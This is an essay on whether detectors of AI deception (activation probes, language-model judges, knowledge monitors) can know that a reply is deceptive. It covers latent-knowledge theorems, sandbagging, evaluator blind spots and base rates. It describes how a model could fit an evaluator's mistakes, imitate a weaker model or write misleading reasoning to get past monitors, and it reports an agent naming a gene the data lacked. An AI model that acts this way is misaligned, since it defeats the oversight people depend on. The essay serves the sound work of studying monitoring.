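Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues more generally that when an instrument learns its mapping from data, part of the reasoning moves into the instrument. Traditionally, scientists design an instrument around a physical relationship, calibrate it against known standards, and then reason about its readings. A thermometer works because mercury expands when heated, and a scientist decides what a reading of 39 degrees shows about a patient. With a learned instrument, the training data and modelling choices help to determine which features of the signal count as relevant and what the instrument measures.

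A scientist using a learned instrument may therefore be uncertain which quantity it measures, whereas with a traditional instrument, they can usually treat uncertainty as a margin around a reading of a known quantity. For instance, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried two training sets, and each yields what could be called a deception score. More precise scores wouldn't show whether the two measure the same thing.

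Another consequence is that the people who use an instrument may not know the assumptions built into it. Žliobaitė gives the example of medical image analysis, where computer scientists often develop and validate a model, and clinicians later use it without access to all the training data or systematic knowledge of how it fails elsewhere. The same could happen to an auditor who receives a finished lie detector.

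Žliobaitė and Boghossian disagree less than it might seem. Žliobaitė says that learned instruments take over inferential work but denies that this gives them intentions, understanding or responsibility for the resulting claims. Boghossian could accept that an instrument does a job scientists used to do by inferring, as a calculator does a job clerks used to do by reasoning, and still deny that the instrument infers.

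### Reasons that a monitor writes out

It is harder to deny that a language model judging transcripts makes inferences. It might write that a reply is a lie because the model being judged claimed to have run a test that does not appear in the log. If someone asks whether the missing entry supports the verdict, the judge can discuss the question and perhaps change its verdict. This is at least the outward form of the ability Pettit thought robots lacked.

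Something like this would be enough if a person's reasons for a belief were the ones they would give if asked. Boghossian considers this proposal but rejects it, because a reason must have led the person to the belief, and being disposed to cite it afterwards cannot make that true. What people say about their reasons can still be good evidence of what led them to a belief.

For a judge, then, the question is whether the written reasons produced the grade. If the judge writes the grade first, the explanation cannot have influenced it, because a language model computes each token from the ones before it. The same considerations may still have shaped both. If the explanation comes first, it can influence the grade, but the judge also has the whole transcript and might have given the same grade whatever explanation it wrote.

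Researchers can investigate whether a judge's verdict depends on its stated reasons by editing the explanation. Suppose a judge writes that the log contains no test and then gives a grade of 9 out of 10 for lying. Researchers could change only that sentence, so that it says the log does contain the test, and let the judge finish. If the grade stays at 9, the verdict probably didn't depend on that sentence. But the grade might also stay the same because the edited sentence contradicts the transcript, so they would need to try several kinds of edit.

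If the grade drops to 2, the sentence had an effect, but the coffee example shows that an effect is not enough for inference. A better test is whether the grade responds to how well the reason supports the verdict. For instance, adding that the log covers a different day should lower the grade, even though the log still contains no test. A judge that responded properly to many such changes could reasonably be said to infer, at least by Smithies' standard. It might also satisfy the taking condition, though not Boghossian's requirement of responsibility.

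### Justifying the step from evidence to verdict

People often infer things badly, so even a detector that infers may not know. The philosopher Richard Fumerton holds that to be justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be justified in believing E and in believing that E makes P probable. Someone who predicts rain from tea leaves may satisfy the taking condition and be right about where the leaves are, but they fail Fumerton's second requirement because they have no good reason to think that tea leaves make rain probable.

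For a probe, E is that the activations have certain values, and P is that the reply is deceptive. Strictly speaking, the probe fails both clauses because it has no beliefs. One could be generous about the first clause and count the probe's input as something like a justified belief, since the software that records activations rarely makes mistakes. The probe would still fail the second, because it has no grounds for trusting the connection its weights make between activations and deception. If someone had swapped all the labels before training, the probe would flag honest replies by the same procedure, and nothing in it would indicate the error. People, not the probe, have the grounds for trusting the connection, such as test results and facts about how the researchers built the data.

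A language model judge does better because it has the transcript and background knowledge about why a claim that contradicts a log might be a lie. But it usually lacks information about how often its own verdicts are right, unless someone includes that in the prompt.

Fumerton's second clause raises a worry similar to Carroll's. If a person can be justified in believing that E makes P probable only by a further inference, that inference needs its own justified belief about probability, and so on. Fumerton answers that people must be able to grasp some of these connections without inference. That may work for simple logical relations, but nobody can tell by reflection alone that a certain direction in a model's activation space makes deception probable, so for a probe the evidence has to come from testing.

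Alvin Goldman, who developed process reliabilism, proposed an account in 1979 that drops the second clause. He called a process that operates on beliefs conditionally reliable if its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are true. Valid deduction is perfectly conditionally reliable, even though it can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. On Goldman's account, a belief is justified if a conditionally reliable process produced it from justified beliefs, whether or not the person has any view about the process.

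Suppose a judge treats the monitored model's written reasoning as an accurate account of what the model did. The reasoning is accurate in 80 of 100 transcripts, and the judge gives the right verdict on 76 of those and on only 5 of the other 20. Overall the judge is right 81% of the time, but its conditional reliability, which counts only the cases where the reasoning is accurate, is 76/80, or 95%. On Goldman's account, its verdicts on the other 20 are justified only if the judge is also justified in trusting the written reasoning. That can't be taken for granted in lie detection, because a deceptive model may write misleading reasoning. The judge could instead start from the safer premise that the model wrote such-and-such. That premise is true in all 100 cases, so the conditional reliability of the step from it to a verdict is only 81%.

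Goldman's account suits detectors because it doesn't require them to assess their own evidence, though they would still need beliefs as inputs and outputs. The account also has a well-known difficulty. Boghossian points out that jumping from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem would never lead from truth to falsehood, yet a person who made the jump without a proof would not be justified. He calls this a puzzle for many reliabilist views. A probe that tracked deception perfectly, for reasons nobody understood, would raise the same puzzle. An externalist like Goldman might reply that the jump seems unjustified because nobody can generally make such jumps successfully, whereas the probe would succeed over many cases.

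### Verdicts without inference

A detector might not need to infer. When people see a cup in front of them, they normally come to believe it is there without inferring it. In 1973 David Armstrong proposed that such non-inferential beliefs are knowledge when they stand to the facts as the readings of a good thermometer stand to the temperature. There has to be a lawlike connection between someone in the believer's condition having the belief and the belief being true. The believer doesn't have to know about the connection or be able to give reasons.

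A probe is more like Armstrong's thermometer than like someone solving a problem, so Armstrong's account avoids the difficulty about inference, but it raises two others. First, Armstrong was explaining when a belief is knowledge, and he did not suggest that thermometers know the temperature. Second, the connection has to be lawlike. A thermometer may fail in extreme cold, but physicists can say when and why. No one has yet stated the conditions under which a deception probe works. The probe that Natarajan and colleagues built separated lies from honest replies almost perfectly on one data set and did worse than chance on another, though both concerned the same model.

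Fred Dretske described another way to know something without explicit reasoning. A driver can see that the tank is half full by looking at the fuel gauge, without seeing any fuel. This counts as seeing that the tank is half full only if the gauge would not read "half" unless the tank were half full, and the driver relies on that fact. A learner might have to reason from the reading to the fuel level, but an experienced driver does not. The driver has the knowledge, and the gauge needs no beliefs. A deception probe's flag could work the same way only if it would not have appeared unless the reply was deceptive. A probe that also fires when honest replies discuss deception doesn't meet that condition in general.

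### How Neptune became observable

The main result of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest AI system. The paper calls a fact observable for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. It illustrates the distinction with the discovery of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers first inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Gottfried Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. In the paper's diagrams, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision.

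The inference satisfied both of Fumerton's clauses fairly well. Astronomers had good measurements of Uranus, and Newton's theory of gravity gave them reason to think that an unseen planet would explain the irregularities. But the belief was only as secure as that explanation. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, later inferred from Mercury's orbit that there was a planet even closer to the sun. That planet doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. Before anyone looked, the reasoning about Mercury seemed much like the reasoning about Uranus.

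Once Galle had seen Neptune, belief in the planet no longer depended on inference from Uranus's orbit. An astronomer who had misunderstood that orbit could still have seen Neptune through the telescope. The observation also let astronomers measure the error in the calculation, which they could not have done by calculating further.

Seeing Neptune still required some background knowledge. Galileo had seen it through a telescope more than two centuries earlier and recorded it as a star, whereas Galle had a star chart that didn't show it. A person can have access to a signal without being able to tell what it shows. The paper makes a similar point with a drone that sends its operator camera footage and measurements from a laser scanner. The operator can't interpret the measurements, so the AI system may know much more than the operator about the shape of nearby objects. Activations are like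 the scanner data, because researchers can record every number and still be unable to see whether a reply is deceptive.

Observability can also be a matter of degree. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, measures how much of what determines an outcome stays hidden from an observer:

Gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

Here C stands for the causal factors, O for what the observer has access to, I for mutual information and H for entropy. The same formula applies to a single hidden fact. The verdict of the 90% accurate detector described earlier carries 0.53 of the 1 bit in question, so the gap for someone who sees only the verdict is 0.47. Seeing the fact directly would reduce the gap to 0. Improving the detector can shrink the gap, but measuring the improvement requires evidence from another source about which replies were deceptive. Galle's sighting was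 separate evidence in this sense. He used the calculations from Uranus to decide where to look, but what he saw could have contradicted them.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

A common view is that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false premise. The philosopher Ted Warfield gave a counterexample in 2005. A speaker with 100 handouts counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that there are enough handouts. The speaker counted one person twice, and there are actually 52. The premise is false, but it seems obvious that the speaker knows there are enough handouts. Defenders of the view reply that the knowledge rests on a nearby truth the speaker also believes, such as that there are roughly 53 people.

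A judge's explanation can be wrong in the same harmless way. Suppose a model claims to have run ten tests, the log shows three, and the judge miscounts them as four. The claim is false on either count, so if the judge can know anything, the miscount is no reason to deny that it knows the claim is false. But suppose the judge misreads a complete log as empty and concludes that the reply is deceptive, when the model actually lied about something else in that reply. Correcting the mistake would remove the support for the verdict, so the judge doesn't know that the reply is deceptive, even though it is.

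There is some evidence that language models can succeed while explaining their success wrongly. Chacón Sartori tested them on compiler optimisation, where they had little access to what determined the results, and on choosing settings for training other models, where they had more. The rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations in the first task and 30 points lower in the second. The explanations were coherent in both. The study covered only these two tasks, neither of which involved detecting deception, and the 61-point difference between the two gaps had a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91 points.

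A wrong explanation might also have played no part in producing the verdict. A judge could detect a real contradiction in the transcript, give the correct grade, and then write an explanation citing a different contradiction that isn't there. In that case the false statement was never a premise, and the handout example doesn't apply. An auditor who finds the explanation false loses a reason to trust the verdict but still doesn't know whether it had a better basis that the judge failed to report.

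## What the signals can and cannot settle

A detector's signals may not settle whether a hidden property is present, however well the detector reasons. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, isolates this problem by setting belief and inference aside. It says that an observer knows p exactly when p is true in every state of the world compatible with its observations.

Nobody can know a falsehood in this sense, because the actual state is always among those compatible with the observations. An observer who doesn't know p also knows that they don't know it, which is untrue of people. The definition describes what a perfect reasoner could infer from the observations, so an observer who doesn't meet it can't come to know p by reasoning better about the same observations.

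### Knowledge monitors

Engineers use this definition in runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks systems while they run. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, shows how to build a "knowledge monitor" from a model of the system. The model must list the system's possible states, the possible steps between them, and what each step looks like from outside.

The monitor keeps a set of all the states the system could currently be in. After each observation, it replaces this set with the states the system could have moved to from any state in the set while producing that observation. If p holds in every state in the new set, p is known to be true, and if it holds in none, p is known to be false. Otherwise the verdict is "?".

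Suppose a model's reply is either honest or deceptive, and either hedged or plainly worded. The table lists the four states, along with two readings that researchers might take from the model's activations. In this toy example the readings contain no noise.

| State | Wording | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, hedged | hedged | low | high |
| Honest, plain | plain | low | low |
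| Deceptive, hedged | hedged | high | low |
| Deceptive, plain | plain | low | high |

A monitor that observes only the wording can't determine whether a reply is deceptive, because hedged and plain replies are each compatible with one honest state and one deceptive state. Adding reading A resolves this for hedged replies, where the reading is high in the deceptive state and low in the honest one. For plain replies, the reading is low in both states, so the verdict is still "?".

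Reading B is useless by itself, because a high reading fits both an honest hedged reply and a deceptive plain one. Combined with the reply's wording, it identifies the state every time. How much a signal adds therefore depends on what the monitor already observes.

A monitor can also gain knowledge over a conversation. Suppose it again observes only the wording, but the model is either honest throughout or deceptive throughout, and a deceptive model never hedges twice in a row. After one hedged reply, the model could still be honest or deceptive. A second hedged reply in a row rules out deception, so the monitor knows that the model is honest. It can never know that the model is deceptive, because an honest model could produce any sequence of wordings. Computer scientists call a secret event "opaque" when an observer can never know that it has occurred.

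The opposite property is diagnosability, which requires that whenever a fault occurs, the observer eventually knows that it did. Bollig gives one example in which a visible signal always follows a fault two steps later, and another in which faults leave no trace, so nobody can detect them. In a third example, the signal always comes but can take arbitrarily long, which would be enough for an investigation afterwards but not for a monitor meant to stop a deceptive agent before it acts.

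### Why learned monitors fall short

The monitor could rule out deception after two hedged replies only because its model of the system specified that a deceptive system never hedges twice in a row. If any kind of reply could follow any other, no sequence of replies would rule out either honesty or deception. Nobody has a comparable model of a large language model that specifies which activations honest and deceptive replies can produce. Labelled examples don't provide one, because they show that certain combinations of activations and labels occur but can't show that a combination never occurs.

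Learned monitors also make mistakes. Under Dretske's definition of information, a flag that sometimes appears on honest replies isn't enough by itself for knowledge of deception in the strict sense. By the same standard, a driver wouldn't know from the fuel gauge that the tank is half full, because gauges sometimes stick.

For this reason, most epistemologists are fallibilists: they hold that people can know something even when their evidence doesn't rule out every possible error. Some fallibilists say that a person needs to rule out only the relevant possibilities, and the possibility that a gauge is stuck may not be relevant when the car is new. Others ask how probable the evidence makes the conclusion.

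Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 replies are deceptive, and that the model hedges in 60% of its deceptive replies and 30% of its honest ones. Then 600 deceptive and 2,700 honest replies are hedged, so a hedged reply has an 18% chance of being deceptive. Suppose also that an activation reading is high for 90% of deceptive replies and 5% of honest ones, whether or not they hedge. Among hedged replies with a high reading, 540 are deceptive and 135 are honest, so the chance of deception is 80%. If a second reading with the same error rates is also high, the chance rises to almost 99%, but only if the two readings err independently, which two probes trained on the same data probably don't.

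Under the strict definition, the verdict is "?" at every stage, although the evidence has become much stronger. A fallibilist can recognise the improvement but has to say how much evidence is enough, or which possibilities someone may ignore. The strict definition is still useful for showing that certain signals cannot settle a question by themselves.

### The theorem on latent knowledge

Developers could try to train an AI system to tell them what it knows, instead of looking for signs of that knowledge. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction on the online forum LessWrong, describes a system that predicts what cameras will show if people carry out a plan. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The system may represent the tampering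 even though the footage it predicts looks fine.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the original contrast between two things such a system could learn. A "direct translator" answers from the system's own representation of what is happening, whereas a "human simulator" gives the answer a human judge would reach after seeing only part of the evidence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* replaces the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", because the judge may be a machine.

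The paper's setting has a fact that is latent for the developers, such as whether a piece of code is correct. The AI system receives observations and gives an answer, an evaluator makes a best guess about the fact, and the system gets a reward if its answer matches that guess. An honest system gives the answer it considers most probable. That answer can still be false, just as a football referee can sincerely make a wrong call by relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer it expects from the evaluator.

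Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A capable honest system and a capable simulator both match all 1,000 labels. They differ only when code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system then calls the code incorrect, and the simulator calls it correct. Checking the labels more carefully wouldn't separate the two systems, because the labels are already right, and neither would adding more code of the same kind.

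The theorem generalises this example. Training may produce the simulator if the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some case outside it, and if nothing in the training process favours one system over another that does equally well. Predictable mistakes by the evaluator during training make the problem worse. If the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, and 30 of the 1,000 pieces of code contain it, an honest system matches 970 labels while a simulator still matches all 1,000. The paper proves that every system that performs optimally is then dishonest. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since the best prediction of the engineer's label may still be the truth.

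The theorem depends most on the assumption of indifference, that for all the developers know, training could produce either system. A critic could object that this is close to assuming the conclusion. Real training may favour one system over the other. Reporting bugs could be easier to learn than modelling an engineer's blind spots, or it could be harder, because the engineer's judgements involve only things that people can notice. The theorem shows that rewarding correct answers can't guarantee honesty unless something else makes training favour the honest system, but it doesn't establish how likely the simulator is.

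The other main assumptions are that the reward depends only on behaviour and that the evaluator would be wrong somewhere outside training. The result about predictable mistakes also requires that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward. The setup makes the developers' task easier than it really is by assuming that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. In practice, an honest system might have no clear answer to a question about something with no counterpart in its model of the world.

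### What follows for a separate detector

The theorem is about training the system that answers the questions. It doesn't directly cover a detector trained on another model's activations, but much of the reasoning applies if the detector replaces the answering system and the labelling procedure replaces the evaluator. If the labelling procedure gives only correct labels in training but would give wrong ones elsewhere, a detector of deception and a detector of whatever determined the labels fit the training data equally well. For instance, a detector of dishonest instructions would fit Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' data perfectly.

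A detector trained on labelled examples may learn to detect either deception or the output of the labelling procedure. If a weighted sum of activations reveals deception but not the procedure's output, a linear probe will learn to detect deception, because a weighted sum is all it can compute. The reverse could just as well be true. Even a detector that learns the procedure's output will give correct verdicts wherever the procedure would be right, so an auditor who uses it only in those cases may be no worse off.

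Researchers can also add cases in which the candidates disagree, such as honest replies that follow an instruction to be dishonest. The theorem still holds, because the cases that separate the candidates are now part of training. Researchers need a way to label these cases correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) made labelling easier by training models to make systematic errors exactly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. But an error detector trained only on such models could learn to detect "Bob" rather than the errors.

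The theorem does not rule out using a detector to train the monitored model, because it covers only feedback that depends on behaviour alone, and the detector's feedback would also depend on activations. The theorem does not settle whether such training would produce honesty or activations that no longer trigger the detector.

### Observers who cannot tell two cases apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a theory of evaluation from the idea that an observer sorts inputs into groups and can't distinguish inputs in the same group. Its central assumption is that the observer's output depends only on the group. A monitor that puts an honest case and a deceptive case in the same group must therefore give both the same verdict. In the four-state example, sorting by wording alone produces two such groups.

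Under the theory, behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction but, unless the model cooperates, can't show that it lacks one. If an evaluator can distinguish two inputs that need different answers and the model can't, the model must answer both in the same way, so it fails on at least one of them. But a model can draw finer distinctions than the evaluator and still behave as if it didn't.

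This is a problem for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Mahran considers a detector that flags every model that fails to make the distinctions the evaluator makes. If the evaluator tests every input, the detector flags all models that honestly can't make those distinctions and misses any model that perfectly imitates a model equal to the evaluator. A test of such a detector should therefore include honestly weak models, because its true positive rate on models that conceal their ability could look respectable by itself.

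If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model must represent those inputs differently, though this difference doesn't prove deception. The model may also represent two inputs differently when the probe gives the same output for both, because the probe can miss the difference.

According to these results, a sufficiently discriminating model could in principle imitate a weaker one. But it would also have to predict how the weaker model behaves and work out the right replies, which real models may do badly. Mahran adds that a clumsy imitation reveals concealment only to someone with independent reasons to expect honest weak models to behave differently.

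*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that two hypotheses about a model's alignment (whether it has the aims its developers intended) can predict identical behaviour throughout an evaluation and different behaviour outside it. Even unlimited data from the same evaluation wouldn't favour one hypothesis over the other. The paper treats this as non-identifiability, which in statistics means that different underlying facts produce the same distribution of observations.

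Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, ask what a supervisor can learn from text alone. In their example, someone asks a model what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. The honest response is to state the conclusion if the study exists and to decline to answer if it doesn't. A model that receives only the question gives each response with the same probability whether or not the study exists. To respond honestly at least 90% of the time in both situations, it would have to state the conclusion at least 90% of the time and also decline at least 90% of the time. This is impossible because the two probabilities would add up to at least 180%, and they can't exceed 100%.

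Giving the model access to documents could solve that problem, but Mason and Anand argue that a supervisor still couldn't train it to be honest in every case. They assume that some responses are true in one situation and fabricated in another, and that checking them takes more resources than the supervisor has. The supervisor has the same information in both situations, so it must give the same reward. Adding judges doesn't help if each one receives only the previous judge's output, but it can help if a later judge goes back to the original material or if someone provides the resources for a proper check.

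The result applies only where the text is the same and checking takes too many resources. Mason and Anand's own data suggest that text is still useful on average. Across four model families, self-reported confidence separated correct answers from fabrications with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, because the models were more confident when fabricating. Treating high confidence as a warning would raise the AUROC to 0.64–0.72.

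### Ways out

The most obvious remedy is to observe more. Mason and Anand asked four small models 100 questions with known answers and 100 designed to prompt fabrication, and measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of each model's next-token probabilities. Entropy separated correct from fabricated answers with a pooled AUROC of 0.757. Without any checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. Having a reviewer check 30% of the responses raised this to 87.6% when they were chosen by length and 90.2% when they were chosen by entropy.

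That is a useful gain, but the Yamamoto argument still applies to entropy. A model that receives only the question does the same computation whether or not the study exists, so its entropy is the same in both cases. Entropy helps because, over many questions, it tends to be higher when the model fabricates. The tendency reversed for citations, where entropy was lower for invented references than for real ones. Mason and Anand checked citations by looking up whether the source existed.

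According to Mahran's theory, another monitor adds information only if it separates two cases that the existing monitors, taken together, do not. Reading B meets this condition in the four-state example even though it reveals nothing about deception by itself. The theory also covers a model that controls one of the evaluator's sources, such as its own written reasoning. If the evaluator checks that all the sources are consistent, the model can hide only what no other source reveals. An auditor with system logs that the model can't alter could therefore catch a false claim about having run a test, however convincing the written reasoning looks.

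Another remedy is to intervene so that states which normally look alike produce different observations. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, apply this to AI agents that analyse scientific data. They prove that a single run can't show whether an agent based its answer on the data, because another agent could produce the same run but respond differently if the data changed. They therefore removed or reversed the evidence in the data files and ran the agents again.

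Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models answered 18 biology questions with 95% accuracy when they had the data and 83% when they didn't. Only 41% of the answers were both correct and responsive to both kinds of edit. In one run, the agent found that a gene was missing from the data but named it anyway because it had ruled out the other options. A record of that analysis could look careful to a judge. Researchers could similarly change a model's incentive to lie and see whether its replies change, but they would need to know how an honest model would respond.

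The remaining option is to assume something about the system that the observations don't establish. *Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to rely on a weaker assumption when training a model to have an honest persona that reports on its behaviour. The external model that writes the training data sees both a biased and an unbiased system prompt, and knows which response came from which. A reviewer who saw only the responses would lack this information, so the persona can no longer fit the data by simulating one. It might still fit the data by simulating a reviewer who had seen the prompts, and could then share that reviewer's mistakes.

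*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead describes a method that tells the model during training how good the oversight is, then asks it in use to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extending a pattern from the kinds of oversight people can provide to one they can't. That may be reasonable, but nobody can check the result against an ideal evaluator's answers.

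## Which error rates count as reliability

A detector could be right almost every time even if its signals never rule out error. According to process reliabilism, such a record may be all that justification requires. Goldman (1979) developed the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* by comparing ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation lead to unjustified beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to justified ones. Goldman's explanation is that the second group produces mostly true beliefs. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

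Justification then comes in degrees. Someone who thinks they saw a mountain goat is better justified if it stood 30 yards away than if they glimpsed it from a great distance, because people make fewer mistakes at 30 yards.

Goldman doesn't say how reliable a process has to be, but it need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that the proportion of true beliefs must be greater than one half, and presumably much greater. Goldman also leaves open whether this means the actual proportion or the one that would occur in other realistic circumstances. He thinks people ordinarily assume the two are about the same, but they can differ widely for a detector. A probe that has only scored ordinary chat may have an excellent actual record and still fail when someone first uses it to monitor agents.

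The theory is about beliefs, and a linear probe probably has none, but the theory can still apply to an auditor who believes the probe's flag. Goldman, with some hesitation, counts only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the belief-forming process. On this view, the auditor's process is something like reading the flag and trusting it, and the probe is part of the auditor's surroundings, as a fuel gauge is part of a driver's. A newer version of the theory treats the algorithm itself as the process.

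### Reliabilism for algorithms

Durán and Formanek developed this version, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018). A simulation can run more steps than any person could check, so nobody can justify its results by going over the calculation. On their account, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

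Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek want scientists to be able to give reasons for calling a simulation reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether substantially different models give the same result;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
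- expert knowledge, which they consider a rather weak source by itself.

Each source has to be reliable too. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, and the evidence for this comes from what he calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as error rates and tolerance of new kinds of data. Others concern whether the algorithm properly uses scientific concepts and expert knowledge. The rest are social, such as whether other researchers have debated and replicated the results.

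Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. They used about 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network's AUROC was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but AUROC does not measure the share of correct classifications. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real regularity in the photos. Durán still denies that the network's classification justifies believing that a person is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only facial features.

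By these standards the evidence for the 2025 linear probe is mixed. The probe did well on its original tests, but similar probes later failed on some data, and it has hardly any history of use. Computational reliabilism sensibly implies that a high AUROC isn't enough to show that a probe is reliable. But Durán leaves open how much each indicator should count when they conflict.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan argue in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that expert judgement and a history of use are good indicators of reliability in a field with settled standards, but that machine learning often disrupts the standards of the fields that adopt it. They suggest that computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose what it is supposed to provide. This concern applies with some force to lie detectors for language models, since researchers still disagree about what should count as deception.

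Durán also concedes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Grote and colleagues explain that this can happen to any trained model because its accuracy is the probability that it will be right about a case drawn from a particular distribution. The same model can therefore have a different accuracy for each population it is used on.

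### The same monitor at different base rates

To call a monitor reliable, then, is to leave out which rate is high and over which cases. Suppose a monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that a company runs it on a million replies. If 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, there are 1,000 deceptive replies, and the monitor flags 950 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 honest replies, which is 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or 8.7%. In general, with a true positive rate t, a false positive rate f and a base rate b,

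share of flags that are correct = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

The table gives the results for four base rates.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct | "Honest" verdicts that are correct | All verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 99.95% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 99.995% | 99.0% |
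| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.9995% | 99.0% |

The monitor is the same in every row, and about 99% of its verdicts are correct in each, so a developer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. But its flags are correct nine times in ten in the top row and less than one time in a hundred in the bottom row.

Even in the bottom row, a flag is evidence. It raises the chance that a reply is deceptive from 0.01% to 0.9%, and a team that reads only the 10,094 flagged replies out of 1,000,000 will find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. The monitor is useful for deciding what to read, but a flag does not justify believing that a particular reply is deceptive. For 95% of flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000.

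A monitor that ignores its input and always gives the verdict "honest" detects no deception. Yet if 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, it is right 99.99% of the time, more often than the monitor in the table, which is right 99.0% of the time.

This is a problem for any account that bases knowledge on the proportion of true outputs. If a high proportion were enough, someone who believed every verdict of the useless monitor would be justified each time, and better justified than a user of the real one. Whenever a reply was honest, they would seem to know that it was, even though the monitor never examined it. The rarity of deception may well give them a good reason to think the reply is honest, but the monitor's verdict adds nothing to that reason.

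A reliabilist could answer that the proportion of correct verdicts should be measured over a wider range of situations. William Alston, for example, calls a process reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of the situations people typically encounter. The useless monitor would be right only half the time in a setting where half of all replies were deceptive. But if deception is rare in most places where companies use language models, the useless monitor also passes Alston's test.

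Reporting the two error rates separately is more informative. The useless monitor has a false positive rate of 0%, but its true positive rate is also 0%, which shows that it can't tell deceptive replies from honest ones. This standard departs from Goldman's definition because it requires an ability to discriminate, not just mostly true outputs. Good error rates are still not enough to justify believing a flag, since the real monitor has them in every row of the table and justification also depends on the base rate. Philosophers have proposed testing the belief itself, which they call sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false.

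### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The same arithmetic applies to lie detectors for people, such as the polygraph, which records bodily responses like heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical case in which 10,000 employees take the test and 10 of them are spies. It assumes an accuracy index, the same measure as the AUROC, of 0.90.

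If examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 employees fail the test, and 1,598 of them are loyal. Only about 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With a much stricter threshold, 41 employees fail, 39 of them loyal, and 8 of the 10 spies pass. The stricter threshold classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

Base rates are only part of the problem with using polygraphs for screening, because the error rates may also differ from those found in investigations of specific events. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), much of the evidence for polygraphs comes from such investigations, for example of crimes, where the tests distinguish lies from truth well above chance but far from perfectly. The National Research Council called the evidence overall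 "scanty and scientifically weak". An examiner who knows about a particular theft can ask about its details, while someone screening employees for unknown offences has to ask broader questions.

Many test sets in language model research resemble investigations, because the researchers have arranged a particular lie and deceptive and honest responses are both common. A company that monitors all its traffic is screening, and it usually doesn't know how common deception is or what form it would take.

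### One verdict, many types of process

Even with unlimited data, it would not be obvious which cases to count. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes a woman named Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple nearby. The particular events that led to her belief happened only once, and only a type of process can have a tendency to produce true beliefs. The process that produced Smith's belief belongs to many types. It is an instance of vision, which is fairly reliable, of recognising maples by their leaves, which is probably more reliable, and of identifying trees behind solid obstructions (here, a window pane), which is generally unreliable. Reliabilists have to say which type determines whether she is justified, and this is called the generality problem.

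Goldman pointed out that a process type so narrow that it has only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

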